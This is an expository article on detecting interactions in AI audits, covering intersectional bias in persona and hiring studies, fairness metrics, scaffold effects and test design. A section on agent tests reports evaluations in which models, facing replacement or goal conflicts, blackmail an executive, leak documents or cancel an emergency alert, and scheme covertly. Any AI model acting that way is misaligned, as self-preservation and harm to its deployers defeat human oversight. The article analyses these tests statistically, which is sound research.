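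A model that chooses between two labels applies a cut-off to its score. Even when two features contribute additively to that score, the cut-off can make the label change only if both are present, like a logical AND. When Rahul and colleagues applied the test for hidden bias to simulated additive data, it flagged nearly every question.

### An additive baseline

Instead of using the single-attribute rule, Rahul and colleagues compared each group with an additive prediction. They generated 10,000 fictional Indians, or *personas*, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Each persona appeared in a short scene, such as a wait at a ferry landing, and a language model rated the persona on 82 questionnaire items, for instance whether they are the life of the party. The researchers analysed the answers individually and also combined them into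 nine scale scores, such as extraversion and anxiety.

They assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit caste. They then tested the 738 pairs of levels, such as "woman" with "Muslim", that at least 50 personas shared.

The baseline is an additive model of the answers:

ŷ = c + β(gender) + β(age) + β(orientation) + β(status) + β(religion) + β(caste)

Each term is a vector with one number per question or scale. For every pair, the researchers subtract the predicted answers from the actual ones, average these residuals over the personas in the pair, and take the length of the resulting vector, which they call the *additive residual distance*. This distance measures the size of an interaction but not its direction.

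The model includes all six attributes even though each test concerns only two. If the Muslim women in the sample happened to be poorer than the other personas, the effect of poverty would appear as an interaction in a model that included only gender and religion.

Noise makes the distance positive for every pair, so the researchers also need to know how large it would be by chance. A common method is to shuffle the identities among the personas and recompute the result many times. But shuffling removes the main effects along with the interactions, so almost any group looks unusual compared with the shuffled data.

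Rahul and colleagues instead adapted a method that David Freedman and David Lane published in 1983. For each persona, Rahul's team kept the additive prediction, randomly flipped the sign of the residual, and added the two together. They repeated this 2,000 times. A real interaction pushes the residuals of a pair in the same direction, so random flips cancel it but leave the main effects unchanged.

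The last step corrects for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, 738 tests would produce about 37 false flags if nothing interacted. The researchers first put all the distances on a common scale, because small groups are noisier. They then record the largest scaled distance in each of the 2,000 artificial datasets, and count a real pair as an interaction only if its scaled distance exceeds 95% of these maxima. This is meant to keep the chance of any false flag in the whole search at 5%.

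### Results on data with known interactions

Nobody knows which identities interact in a language model, so Rahul and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic data. They built 150 datasets from three models' real answers, keeping the main effects but removing the interactions, so any interaction a method flagged would be a false positive. They then added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

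| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule, identities shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute rule, main effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive residual distance, main effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

Shuffling caused nearly all the false flags. When main effects were kept, the single-attribute rule produced fewer false flags than the new distance, whose rate of 8.7% was somewhat above the 5% target. In larger checks with 500 datasets per setting, the new method's rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

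The comparison of 84% with 32% is less convincing because the planted interactions copied a pattern that the new method had found in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair contest. A more informative experiment planted the same interaction in two directions. When a moderate interaction pointed along the sum of the separate effects, the repaired single-attribute rule found it 43% of the time and the new distance found it 38% of the time. When it pointed at a right angle to the sum, the rule found it 0% of the time and the new distance 53%. The rule's weakness at right angles matters because, with nine scales, most directions are close to a right angle to any given one.

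With randomly chosen pairs and answers rounded to whole numbers, the new distance detected 30% of smaller interactions and the repaired rule detected 5%. When the interactions were twice as large, the new distance detected 78% and the repaired rule 69%, but the new distance produced more false flags.

An auditor can also use an additive baseline without the new distance. Rahul and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression with an interaction term for each outcome, using standard errors that allow noise to differ between groups. On scale scores, these regressions found 76% of the planted interactions and had a false flag in 9.3% of datasets, which was almost as good as the new method. When an interaction was confined to a single question, they found it 97% of the time, against 53% for the new method, but about half of their flags in that test were false.

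### Rounding creates interactions

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, which is a problem for every method. Suppose a model's underlying score on a question is 2.2, two identities add 0.2 each, and scores above 2.5 become a 3. With either identity alone, the score is 2.4 and the answer is still 2. With both, the score is 2.6 and the answer is 3. The underlying scores are additive, but the interaction contrast in the answers is 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1.

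When Rahul and colleagues rounded their synthetic answers, almost every pair departed slightly from additivity, and about three of the 738 departed enough that the test was likely to detect it. Excluding flags on those pairs, the test still flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets. Counting every flag as false, as the researchers had said they would before running the study, raises the figure to 40%. The other published methods they tried did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets.

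A control experiment shows that the test was working. The researchers kept the uneven noise that rounding produces but made the average answers exactly additive, and the share of datasets flagged fell to between 3.0% and 6.5%. The extra flags therefore reflected real interactions in the answers, which came from rounding rather than from the underlying scores.

### What the audit found in 13 models

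Rahul and colleagues then audited 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. On scale scores, the additive test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The single-attribute rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, or 7.1%. Only about nine pairs were on both lists, so the single-attribute rule mostly picked out different groups. The share flagged also depends on how the answers are summarised. On individual questions, the additive test flagged 7.5% of pairs.

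Pairs combining gender identity with sexual orientation accounted for a third of the flags on scale scores but fewer than 2% of the tested pairs. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 13 models, and "man" interacted with "queer" in 12. These three findings are not independent. When the researchers added a term for queer transgender personas to the additive model, the interaction between "man" and "queer" remained significant in only four of the 12 models. Some of the other flagged pairs are contradictory, such as men described as lesbian, so the models may have reacted to the contradiction.

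The effects were small. A typical model scored a queer transgender persona's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. When the researchers reworded all the prompts, this drop weakened or disappeared in most models, although the two labels still interacted. In a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again. The evidence that these two attributes interact is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the direction of their interaction or for most of the individual pairs.

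The researchers also changed labels within otherwise identical descriptions. Each description came in four versions, with neither label changed, only the first, only the second, or both, so the interaction contrast can be calculated directly. As a reference, they changed "adult" to "senior citizen" and "middle class" to "upper middle class", where they expected little interaction.

| First change | Second change | Models with a larger interaction than the reference |
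|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person | Heterosexual to queer | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman | Heterosexual to queer | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit | Rich to poor working class | 12 of 13 |

The interaction between caste and class was about as large as the one between "transgender person" and "queer", but the main audit missed it. The list of castes was so long that 47 pairs of caste and class had fewer than 50 personas each, and the researchers left those pairs out.

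### Fairness metrics that measure only the gap

Other audits skip the comparison with single identities and measure how far apart the groups are. Kanubala and Valera tested several such metrics on five synthetic loan datasets of 10,000 applicants each. One dataset had no bias, and the others had bias by one attribute, additive bias by gender and race, bias only through an interaction, or both additive bias and an interaction. Every metric was close to zero without bias and highest when both additive bias and an interaction were present. The metrics were higher for additive bias than for the interaction alone, so Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias.

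That ranking depends on how strong each bias is and on the metric. Consider two lenders with these approval rates, and suppose the four groups are equally large:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Lender B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

One of the metrics, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest. It is 0.33 for both lenders. Another, subgroup unfairness, is a group's share of the population times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. For Black women it is 0.025 at lender A and 0.0375 at lender B, so here it is higher for the lender with the interaction.

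The firmer result is that the metrics cannot distinguish the two kinds of bias. Every metric rose when Kanubala and Valera gradually strengthened the additive bias, and also when they strengthened the interaction. A high score shows that some group is at a disadvantage, but not whether its identities interact.

Their definition of purely intersectional discrimination is also narrower than it seems, because it requires both main effects to be zero. Lender B does not meet it, because although only Black women are worse off, this lowers the average for all women and for all Black applicants by 10 points. The interaction-only dataset fails for the same reason, since its extra bias applies only to people with both identities. Strictly, only a reversal fits the definition, such as a lender that favours white women over white men and Black men over Black women by the same amount.

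### Do hiring audits test against a sum?

Several large hiring audits report effects specific to combinations of race and gender, but not all of them compare those effects with a sum. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random and gave each résumé a name that suggests a race and a gender. They then compared each group with white men:

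| | White | Black | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |

They did not report a test against the sum, but we can calculate the difference from their numbers. If the effects of race and gender were additive, Black women would score 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080 relative to white men. They actually scored +0.379, which gives an interaction contrast of 0.459. This is larger than any of the three published differences from white men.

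The published significance levels also allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The average effect of a Black name, −0.074, was significant only at the 10% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the four group averages are equally precise, the standard error of the interaction contrast is about twice that, so the contrast is more than five standard errors from zero. A Black name lowered men's scores and raised women's, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. The rise for women is less certain, at roughly two and a half standard errors from zero.

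Before publishing the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues extended it to four more models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), supports its claim of intersectional bias by noting that Black women's outcomes differ from those of Black men and white women. Purely additive effects would also produce these differences. The GPT-3.5 scores are better evidence of intersectional bias than this comparison.

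The interaction is small on a 100-point scale, but it matters near a cut-off. If an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants get the job. Compared with white men, the chance of being hired is 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. Adding the differences for white women and Black men predicts no gap between Black women and white men, so the whole 1.7 points is an interaction.

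Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested interactions directly in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, using a full factorial design, which covers every combination of levels. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 matches between 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions on a 10-point scale. An additive model explained 90% of the variance, and a random forest, which can represent interactions, explained 93% on the same data.

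On average, an Arabic man's name changed the score by only 0.001 points compared with a European man's. But among candidates who matched the project perfectly, it lowered the score by 0.026 points, while the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names. These opposing effects cancelled out in the average, and both were tiny compared with the 2.25-point experience penalty. The profiles included no Arabic women's names, so the study could not test whether gender and ethnicity interact.

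Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted identical résumés under 18 names to eight AI platforms. The main analysis compares groups defined by race and gender and corrects for the number of comparisons. Webster also tests interactions, but without a correction, and treats those results as exploratory. The platforms offered 13 model versions, and the study used three résumés. One interaction test for each pairing of model version and résumé would make 39 tests, and about two would be significant by chance.

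Webster also found that some seemingly unbiased models could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score has no main effects and no interactions, so it passes tests for both for a reason unrelated to fairness.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, by Wilson and Caliskan, reports much larger group differences. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the models preferred Black women's names 67% of the time and Black men's names 15% of the time. These two figures alone do not establish an interaction, because we would also have to compare the gap between them with the gap between white women and white men.

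### When the audit's design moves the result

The way an auditor presents candidates can affect a model's decisions as much as who the candidates are. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four. Names suggested race and gender. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

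In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so the position effect is comparable to the demographic one but not reliably larger. The study also does not rule out some bias. In hiring, it rules out a ranking penalty as large as one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

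That earlier study found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Such a reversal would be an interaction between race and the format of the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of it in their three domains. Format did matter in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, where models consistently preferred women's names when comparing two CVs but showed a negligible gap when rating each CV alone.

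Side-by-side tests can also be uninformative. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as equal every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of fairness towards any group. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore estimated ranking bias from applications of varying quality, giving each race strong and weak ones equally often.

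Without this balance, an auditor can find an interaction that does not exist. In one arm of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points compared with white applicants. But the two groups had received different applications, and when the researchers compared them on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. Rahul and colleagues avoid this problem by including all six attributes in their baseline. They also report that the scene in which a persona appeared affected the answers more than the persona's identity did.

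### Objections to an additive baseline

Scholars of intersectionality may object that the concept covers more than a term in a regression. Some critics Webster cites argue that race and gender are systems of power that shape how an evaluator sees a person, not separate attributes that an auditor can vary one at a time. On this view, "the effect of gender" averaged over castes makes little sense. Rahul and colleagues present additivity only as a working definition. A test for interactions can't confirm or refute a theory about institutions, but it can check the narrower claim, which many audits make, that a model treats a combination of attributes differently from what the individual attributes would predict.

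Whether two features interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a lender approves 40% of white men, and being a woman and being Black each halve that rate, so it approves 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Adding the two losses predicts 0% for Black women, so their actual rate is 10 points higher than predicted. On a logarithmic scale, there is no interaction. Black women have the lowest approval rate on either scale, so a report that mentioned only the interaction would be misleading.

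Another objection is that additive harm is still harm. At lender A, race and gender don't interact, but Black women's approval rate is 20 points below white men's. An auditor should report the total gap as well as the interaction. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Removing the separate biases against women and against Black applicants would fix lender A completely. At lender B, raising approval rates for all women and all Black applicants would also raise them for white women and Black men, who were never at a disadvantage. Interactions are also not always harmful. In the GPT-3.5 scores, the interaction raised Black women above every other group.

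A test can also miss interactions in small groups, as the caste results show. Rahul and colleagues warn that a pair the test does not flag may still have an interaction too small to detect. An auditor using invented applicants can generate more members of a small group or change two labels in the same description, which is often impossible with real applicants. Even with invented applicants, someone has to suspect the right combination first, as the researchers did with caste and class.

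Testing pairs of attributes can also miss interactions among three. Kanubala and Valera cite a field experiment in which employers were less likely to interview women with Turkish names than women with German ones, and less likely still if those with Turkish names wore a headscarf. A bias that depends on ethnicity, gender and religion together may not show up in any pair. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions among three attributes, their test flagged the pairs involved only if the interaction was large.

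## Interactions among prompts, tools and tasks in tests of AI agents

A discrimination audit varies attributes of a person and keeps everything else the same. Tests of AI agents have more components that can vary. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or an email account. The software around the model, called its *scaffold*, writes its instructions, runs its tools and controls its next input. The result of a test therefore depends on the model, the instructions, the scaffold, the task and the scorer, which is the rule or second model that labels each run a success or failure.

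A tester can vary the prompt, the tools or the task. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) varies only the tools. A model handles money transfers under the same prompts and policies, with and without working tools. This isolates the effect of tools on that task, but can't show whether the effect would be the same on another. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses the agent, the task and the success metric with three other attributes, for 144 runs. Each combination runs only once, so nobody can tell the highest-order interaction from random variation between runs.

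### Five scaffold components in all 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 on/off combinations of five common scaffold components: planning instructions, a tool interface, a working memory, a reasoning template, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by how closely their words match the correct answer.

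An additive model explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores, and adding the ten pairwise terms raised this to 93.7%. Liu then left out each combination in turn, fitted both models to the other 31 and predicted the missing score. The additive model predicted these scores better, with an R² of 0.872 compared with 0.748 for the pairwise model. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently.

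The number of parameters largely explains this result. In a complete, balanced design like this one, a model with p parameters gives each combination's own score a weight of p/32 in its fitted value. If we leave that score out when fitting the model, the error for that combination grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p/32).

| | Additive model | With pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 | 16 |
| Variance unexplained when fitted to all 32 scores | 8.4% | 6.3% |
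| Growth of each error when its score is left out | × 1.23 | × 2 |
| Variance unexplained for left-out scores | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The last row follows from the two above it, because the unexplained variance grows with the square of the errors. The pairwise model would have outperformed the additive model only if its ten extra terms had explained 62% of the variance that the additive model missed, but they explained 25%. If that variance were pure noise, ten of the 26 remaining terms would explain 38% of it on average, so these scores show no sign of pairwise interactions.

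But they could not have revealed small interactions. The additive model's typical error is about 0.028. When Liu used different random seeds to repeat configurations that included tools, their scores typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05, so noise alone could account for most of the error. Noise of that size gives the contrast between two components a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The largest contrast, between reasoning and reflection, was +0.031. An interaction as large as the main effect of planning, −0.033, could easily go unnoticed.

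The high R² also comes mostly from one component. In Liu's published scores, the tool interface alone accounts for 86% of the variance, and for 97.5% in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. As Liu acknowledges, this component includes the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it were at a disadvantage that had little to do with tools. Among the 16 combinations that include the tool interface, an additive model of the other four components explains only 37% of the variance, and it predicts left-out scores less accurately than the average of the other 15 does. The additive model is therefore good evidence that an agent needs the tool interface, but it is little help in choosing which other components to add.

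The evidence for interactions in these scores is equally fragile. In single runs, Liu reports, adding the reasoning template to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent that also had planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, the drop shrank to 0.018, and the configuration that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170. Liu also reports a three-way interaction of +0.175 among tools, reasoning and reflection, which the paper presents as exploratory. Most of it came from the contrast between reasoning and reflection in agents with tools, which fell from 0.126 in the single run to 0.045 over ten seeds.

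The evidence that the components interact with the task is better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same 8B model answered 22% correctly with tools alone and 43% with reasoning and reflection added. On HotpotQA, adding them made almost no difference. In the published GSM8K scores, adding reflection to tools raises accuracy to 33%, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43%. These scores contradict Liu's argument that a developer who added one component at a time would have stopped at tools alone.

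The effect of adding a component may also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's HotpotQA score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten seeds, and raised the 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441 in a single run. The wording of the components also makes a difference. Liu ranked six configurations under three paraphrases of the same instructions, and the rankings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49.

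Few agent experiments have enough repeats to settle questions about interactions, because each run takes many steps. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) varied four properties of a workflow over 16 runs, with two random seeds for each condition. The agent seemed to do better when the workflow had more branches, but the paper warns against interpreting this.

### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

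In a much larger experiment on how scaffolds affect safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer before the first copy finalises it. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the results.

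The benchmarks were BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; a set of questions that test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions; and a combined set that tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the answers and the benchmark explained 15.1%. Because each answer is either safe or unsafe, even a large change in the rate of safe answers explains little of the variance, so the scaffold's small share doesn't mean its effect is negligible. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, which is one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The benchmark's share of the variance is also hard to compare with the scaffold's, because each benchmark defines "safe" differently and some are harder.

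A scaffold's effect also depends heavily on the model and the benchmark, which an average doesn't show. Gringras tested both interactions in log-odds and found overwhelming evidence for each. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it by 0.9 points for Llama 4. By benchmark, the change ranged from a 19.3-point drop on TruthfulQA to an 8.4-point rise on the refusal questions. In the published rates for each model, the interaction between scaffold and model accounts for about as much variance as the scaffold's main effect.

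An average effect close to zero can be just as misleading. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point limit that Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. But it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer.

The clearest reversal is in sycophancy. This table shows how often five of the models resisted the user's opinion, with about 500 questions in each cell:

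| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | +0.13 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +1.23 |

The average change is +0.4 points. The interaction contrast between Llama 4 and Opus is 35.6 points, or 1.94 in log-odds, and rescaling can't remove it because the two models' changes have opposite signs. Those changes are about the same size in points, but Llama 4's is almost twice as large in log-odds.

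Part of the map-reduce effect arises because the scaffold usually drops the multiple-choice options when it splits a question into parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, and four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

Format also interacts with the model. On 70 sycophancy questions, switching from multiple choice to open answers raised the rate of resistance from 42.1% to 75.0% for Opus and from 57.1% to 60.0% for GPT-5.2. Opus resisted less often than GPT-5.2 on multiple choice but more often on open answers, so no change of scale can make these four rates additive. Some of the interaction may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the chosen option in multiple choice while a language model judged the open answers. *SameFact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents, where limiting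 the actions a model could choose from made some models respond more strongly to the same safety-relevant fact and others less strongly.

### Goals, threats and hints

The same questions arise in tests of whether agents cause harm deliberately. In 2025, Anthropic ran experiments on what it calls *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent harms the organisation that deployed it. The researchers varied whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the agent faced replacement. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as measuring whether the agent blackmails an executive, leaks confidential documents or cancels an emergency alert.

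Fortune (2025) reported that most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death when they faced both a conflicting goal and the threat of replacement. Anthropic itself called this scenario "extremely contrived". A high rate with both pressures present does not show that they interact without the rates for each pressure alone and for neither. The results are also dated, because Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

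*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of two attributes, a long-term goal and pressure, in 400 scenarios. The agent always has a harmless short-term task. It may also have a long-term goal, such as keeping itself in use, and it may face pressure, such as a threat of replacement if it fails. A language model judged whether the agent schemed, that is, covertly pursued a misaligned goal. With neither attribute, the rate of scheming was 22–32%, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rate to 74–81% in four of the five models, and adding pressure to the goal made little further difference.

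The effect of pressure is too small to tell whether pressure stops mattering once there is a goal. Suppose the rates are 27% with neither attribute, 32% with pressure and 77% with a goal. The rate with both would be 82% if the effects add in probability, and 81% if they add in log-odds. If the true rate with both is 78%, the interaction contrast is −4 points, or −0.18 in log-odds. With 400 scenarios in each cell, the contrast has a standard error of about 4 points, so an interaction of this size would be indistinguishable from zero.

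Two other attributes in the same experiment have published rates for all four cells. The agents received a light or detailed hint about how to pursue the goal, and some with a light hint also learned that their actions were being monitored.

| Change | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring added | 70.9% to 76.5% | 63.1% to 68.6% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
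| Light hint replaced by a detailed one | 70.9% to 98.0% | 63.1% to 68.7% | 21.6 | 2.75 |

Monitoring raised the rate by almost the same amount in both models, but the detailed hint affected o1 far more than Claude. A tester who had found that monitoring and model combine additively would have been wrong to assume that hints and model do too. The similar increases from monitoring could be due to chance, because each is less than two standard errors from zero.

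Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, which probably inflates these rates. In a comparison with human labels, the judge's accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also flagged) were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. These figures are consistent only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, so the comparison doesn't show that it can recognise a harmless run. If false alarms are more common when the agent has a long-term goal, they account for part of the goal's measured effect.

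Other scenarios give much lower rates. Elstner summarises experiments from 2026 that varied the model, system prompt, tools and features of the environment such as stakes and oversight. Baseline scheming rates were close to zero in all four settings, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt snippets designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but snippets taken from real agent products rarely did. The effect of "adding instructions" therefore depends heavily on which instructions the tester chooses.

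### An interaction that depends on the scorer

Small wording changes can also alter how an agent misbehaves. Thomson built Prism, a system of AI agents that investigates evaluations by changing one feature at a time, and ran it on the blackmail version of the agentic misalignment test. In this version, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down later that day.

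The original test has settings for the agent's goal, the kind of threat it faces and several other attributes. Prism looked instead at text that stays the same in every setting, such as a system prompt line that calls working independently of the user "a strength". It removed a set of these lines about autonomy and compared the results on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Prism's custom scorer, the share of GPT-4.1 runs that used the affair as leverage fell from 85% to 62.5%. But a second model labelled 25 runs from each condition and found leverage in all of them. In those runs, the share with a direct threat fell from 80% to 56%, and Prism's scorer was worse at recognising veiled threats. Opus never used the affair as leverage in either condition.

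The same experiment therefore gives an interaction between wording and model of 22.5 points under one scorer and zero under the other. Neither interaction can be calculated in log-odds, because rates of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. The fall of 22.5 points was also not statistically significant after Prism corrected for the number of comparisons.

Removing text makes a prompt shorter, which could have its own effect. Prism's next round therefore included a third condition that replaced the lines about autonomy with neutral sentences of the same length. Thomson reports that small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect methods, such as asking a trusted ally to do the blackmailing. The test's built-in scorers count blackmail only if the model mentions the leverage in an email to the victim, so a tester who relied on them could mistake a change in method for a drop in blackmail.

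### Which tests to add

Once a tester knows that wordings, judges and test items interact, the question is where to spend the next thousand runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a method called Total Evaluation Error. It splits each score into a constant, main effects, pairwise interactions and noise:

score = average + item + wording + temperature + judge + (item × wording) + (item × judge) + … + noise

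When language models judge the safety of other models' answers, each answer is an item, the wording is how the judge's instructions are phrased, and the temperature controls how random the judge's output is. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount on every answer, the difference is a main effect of the judge. The item × judge term is large when judges approve a similar share of answers but disagree about which ones.

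Messing had three judges assess 141 answers from four models, using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 judgments. The item × judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Judges rated 94% of the answers safe, and the choice of scale matters a lot when ratings are so close to the end of the range. In log-odds, the item × judge share was 87%.

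These variances then predict the error of a planned test. With N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats at a single temperature, and leaving out two temperature terms, the variance of the average score is

item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(N·V) + (item × judge)/(N·M) + (wording × judge)/(V·M) + noise/(N·V·M·R)

where each name stands for the variance of that term. Suppose the variances are 0.30 for items, 0.44 for item × judge, 0.05 for item × wording, 0.01 for wording, 0 for wording × judge and 0.20 for noise. A tester has 100 items, one wording, one judge and no repeats, and can afford to double the number of judgments:

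| How the tester uses the extra judgments | Variance of the average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.0199 | |
| 100 more items | 0.0150 | 25% |
| A second wording | 0.0137 | 31% |
| A second judge | 0.0167 | 16% |
| A second run of everything | 0.0189 | 5% |

The item × judge interaction is by far the largest term, but adding a second wording helps most. The wording shifts every item in the same direction, so its effect doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. A tester who looked only at the shares of variance would have added a judge instead.

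In Messing's safety data, doubling the number of items was the best single step, reducing the variance by 38.7%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the simplest test and reduced the standard error by only another 3%. A pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repeats (180 model calls) is usually enough to find the largest source of error, but it needs at least two judges to detect disagreement between them.

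The method estimates an average, so it suits attributes that a tester wants to average over, such as the phrasing of the judge's instructions. It is much less useful for attributes that are fixed in deployment. A developer who plans to use Opus with map-reduce, for example, needs to test that combination rather than rely on an average across Opus and Llama 4. Messing's model also leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test, which would matter if a judge were more lenient towards some models than others.

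Averaging also can't correct an error that all the judges share. If every judge counts only direct threats as blackmail, adding more judges makes the estimated blackmail rate more precise, but the estimate still leaves out indirect threats.

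## How additivity reduces the number of test cases

An additive model has one constant and, for each attribute, one number for every level beyond the first. If attribute i has kᵢ levels, a tester needs at least 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1) distinct combinations to estimate these numbers, while a full factorial design needs the product of all the kᵢ. Adding a level to an attribute requires only one more test case if the model is additive; otherwise, the tester has to run the new level with every combination of the other attributes' levels.

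The difference is large even for short lists of attributes. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists attributes that US defence testers could vary when a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. Six of them are the user's expertise (three levels), mental workload (four) and available time (three), the kind of jargon in the question (four), how easily a machine can read the documents (four), and whether they cover the topic (two). A full factorial has 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 1,152 combinations, while an additive model needs 15. O'Brien lists dozens more attributes and warns that even a simple system soon has too many to test.

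Estimating the main effects of ten binary attributes takes at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. A Plackett–Burman design uses 12, and a fractional factorial design with 128 also estimates each pairwise interaction separately.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The obvious way to use only 11 combinations is to test a baseline and then change one attribute at a time. The Plackett–Burman design, published in 1946, changes several at once. *Blocking of full factorial designs*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, lists the design's 12 combinations. Each attribute is at its higher level in six combinations and its lower level in the other six. Within each group of six, every other attribute is at its higher level three times. The tester compares the average outputs of the two groups, and if effects are additive, the difference is the effect of that one attribute.

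Both methods work if effects add, but the Plackett–Burman design is much more precise. Suppose each output contains noise with variance σ². Changing one attribute at a time estimates each effect as the difference between two outputs, which has variance 2σ². The Plackett–Burman design uses the difference between two averages of six outputs, which has variance σ²/6 + σ²/6 = σ²/3. This variance is six times smaller, and the design needs only one extra combination. A tester who changes one attribute at a time would need 52 calls to the model to match this precision, with 12 for the baseline and four for each change.

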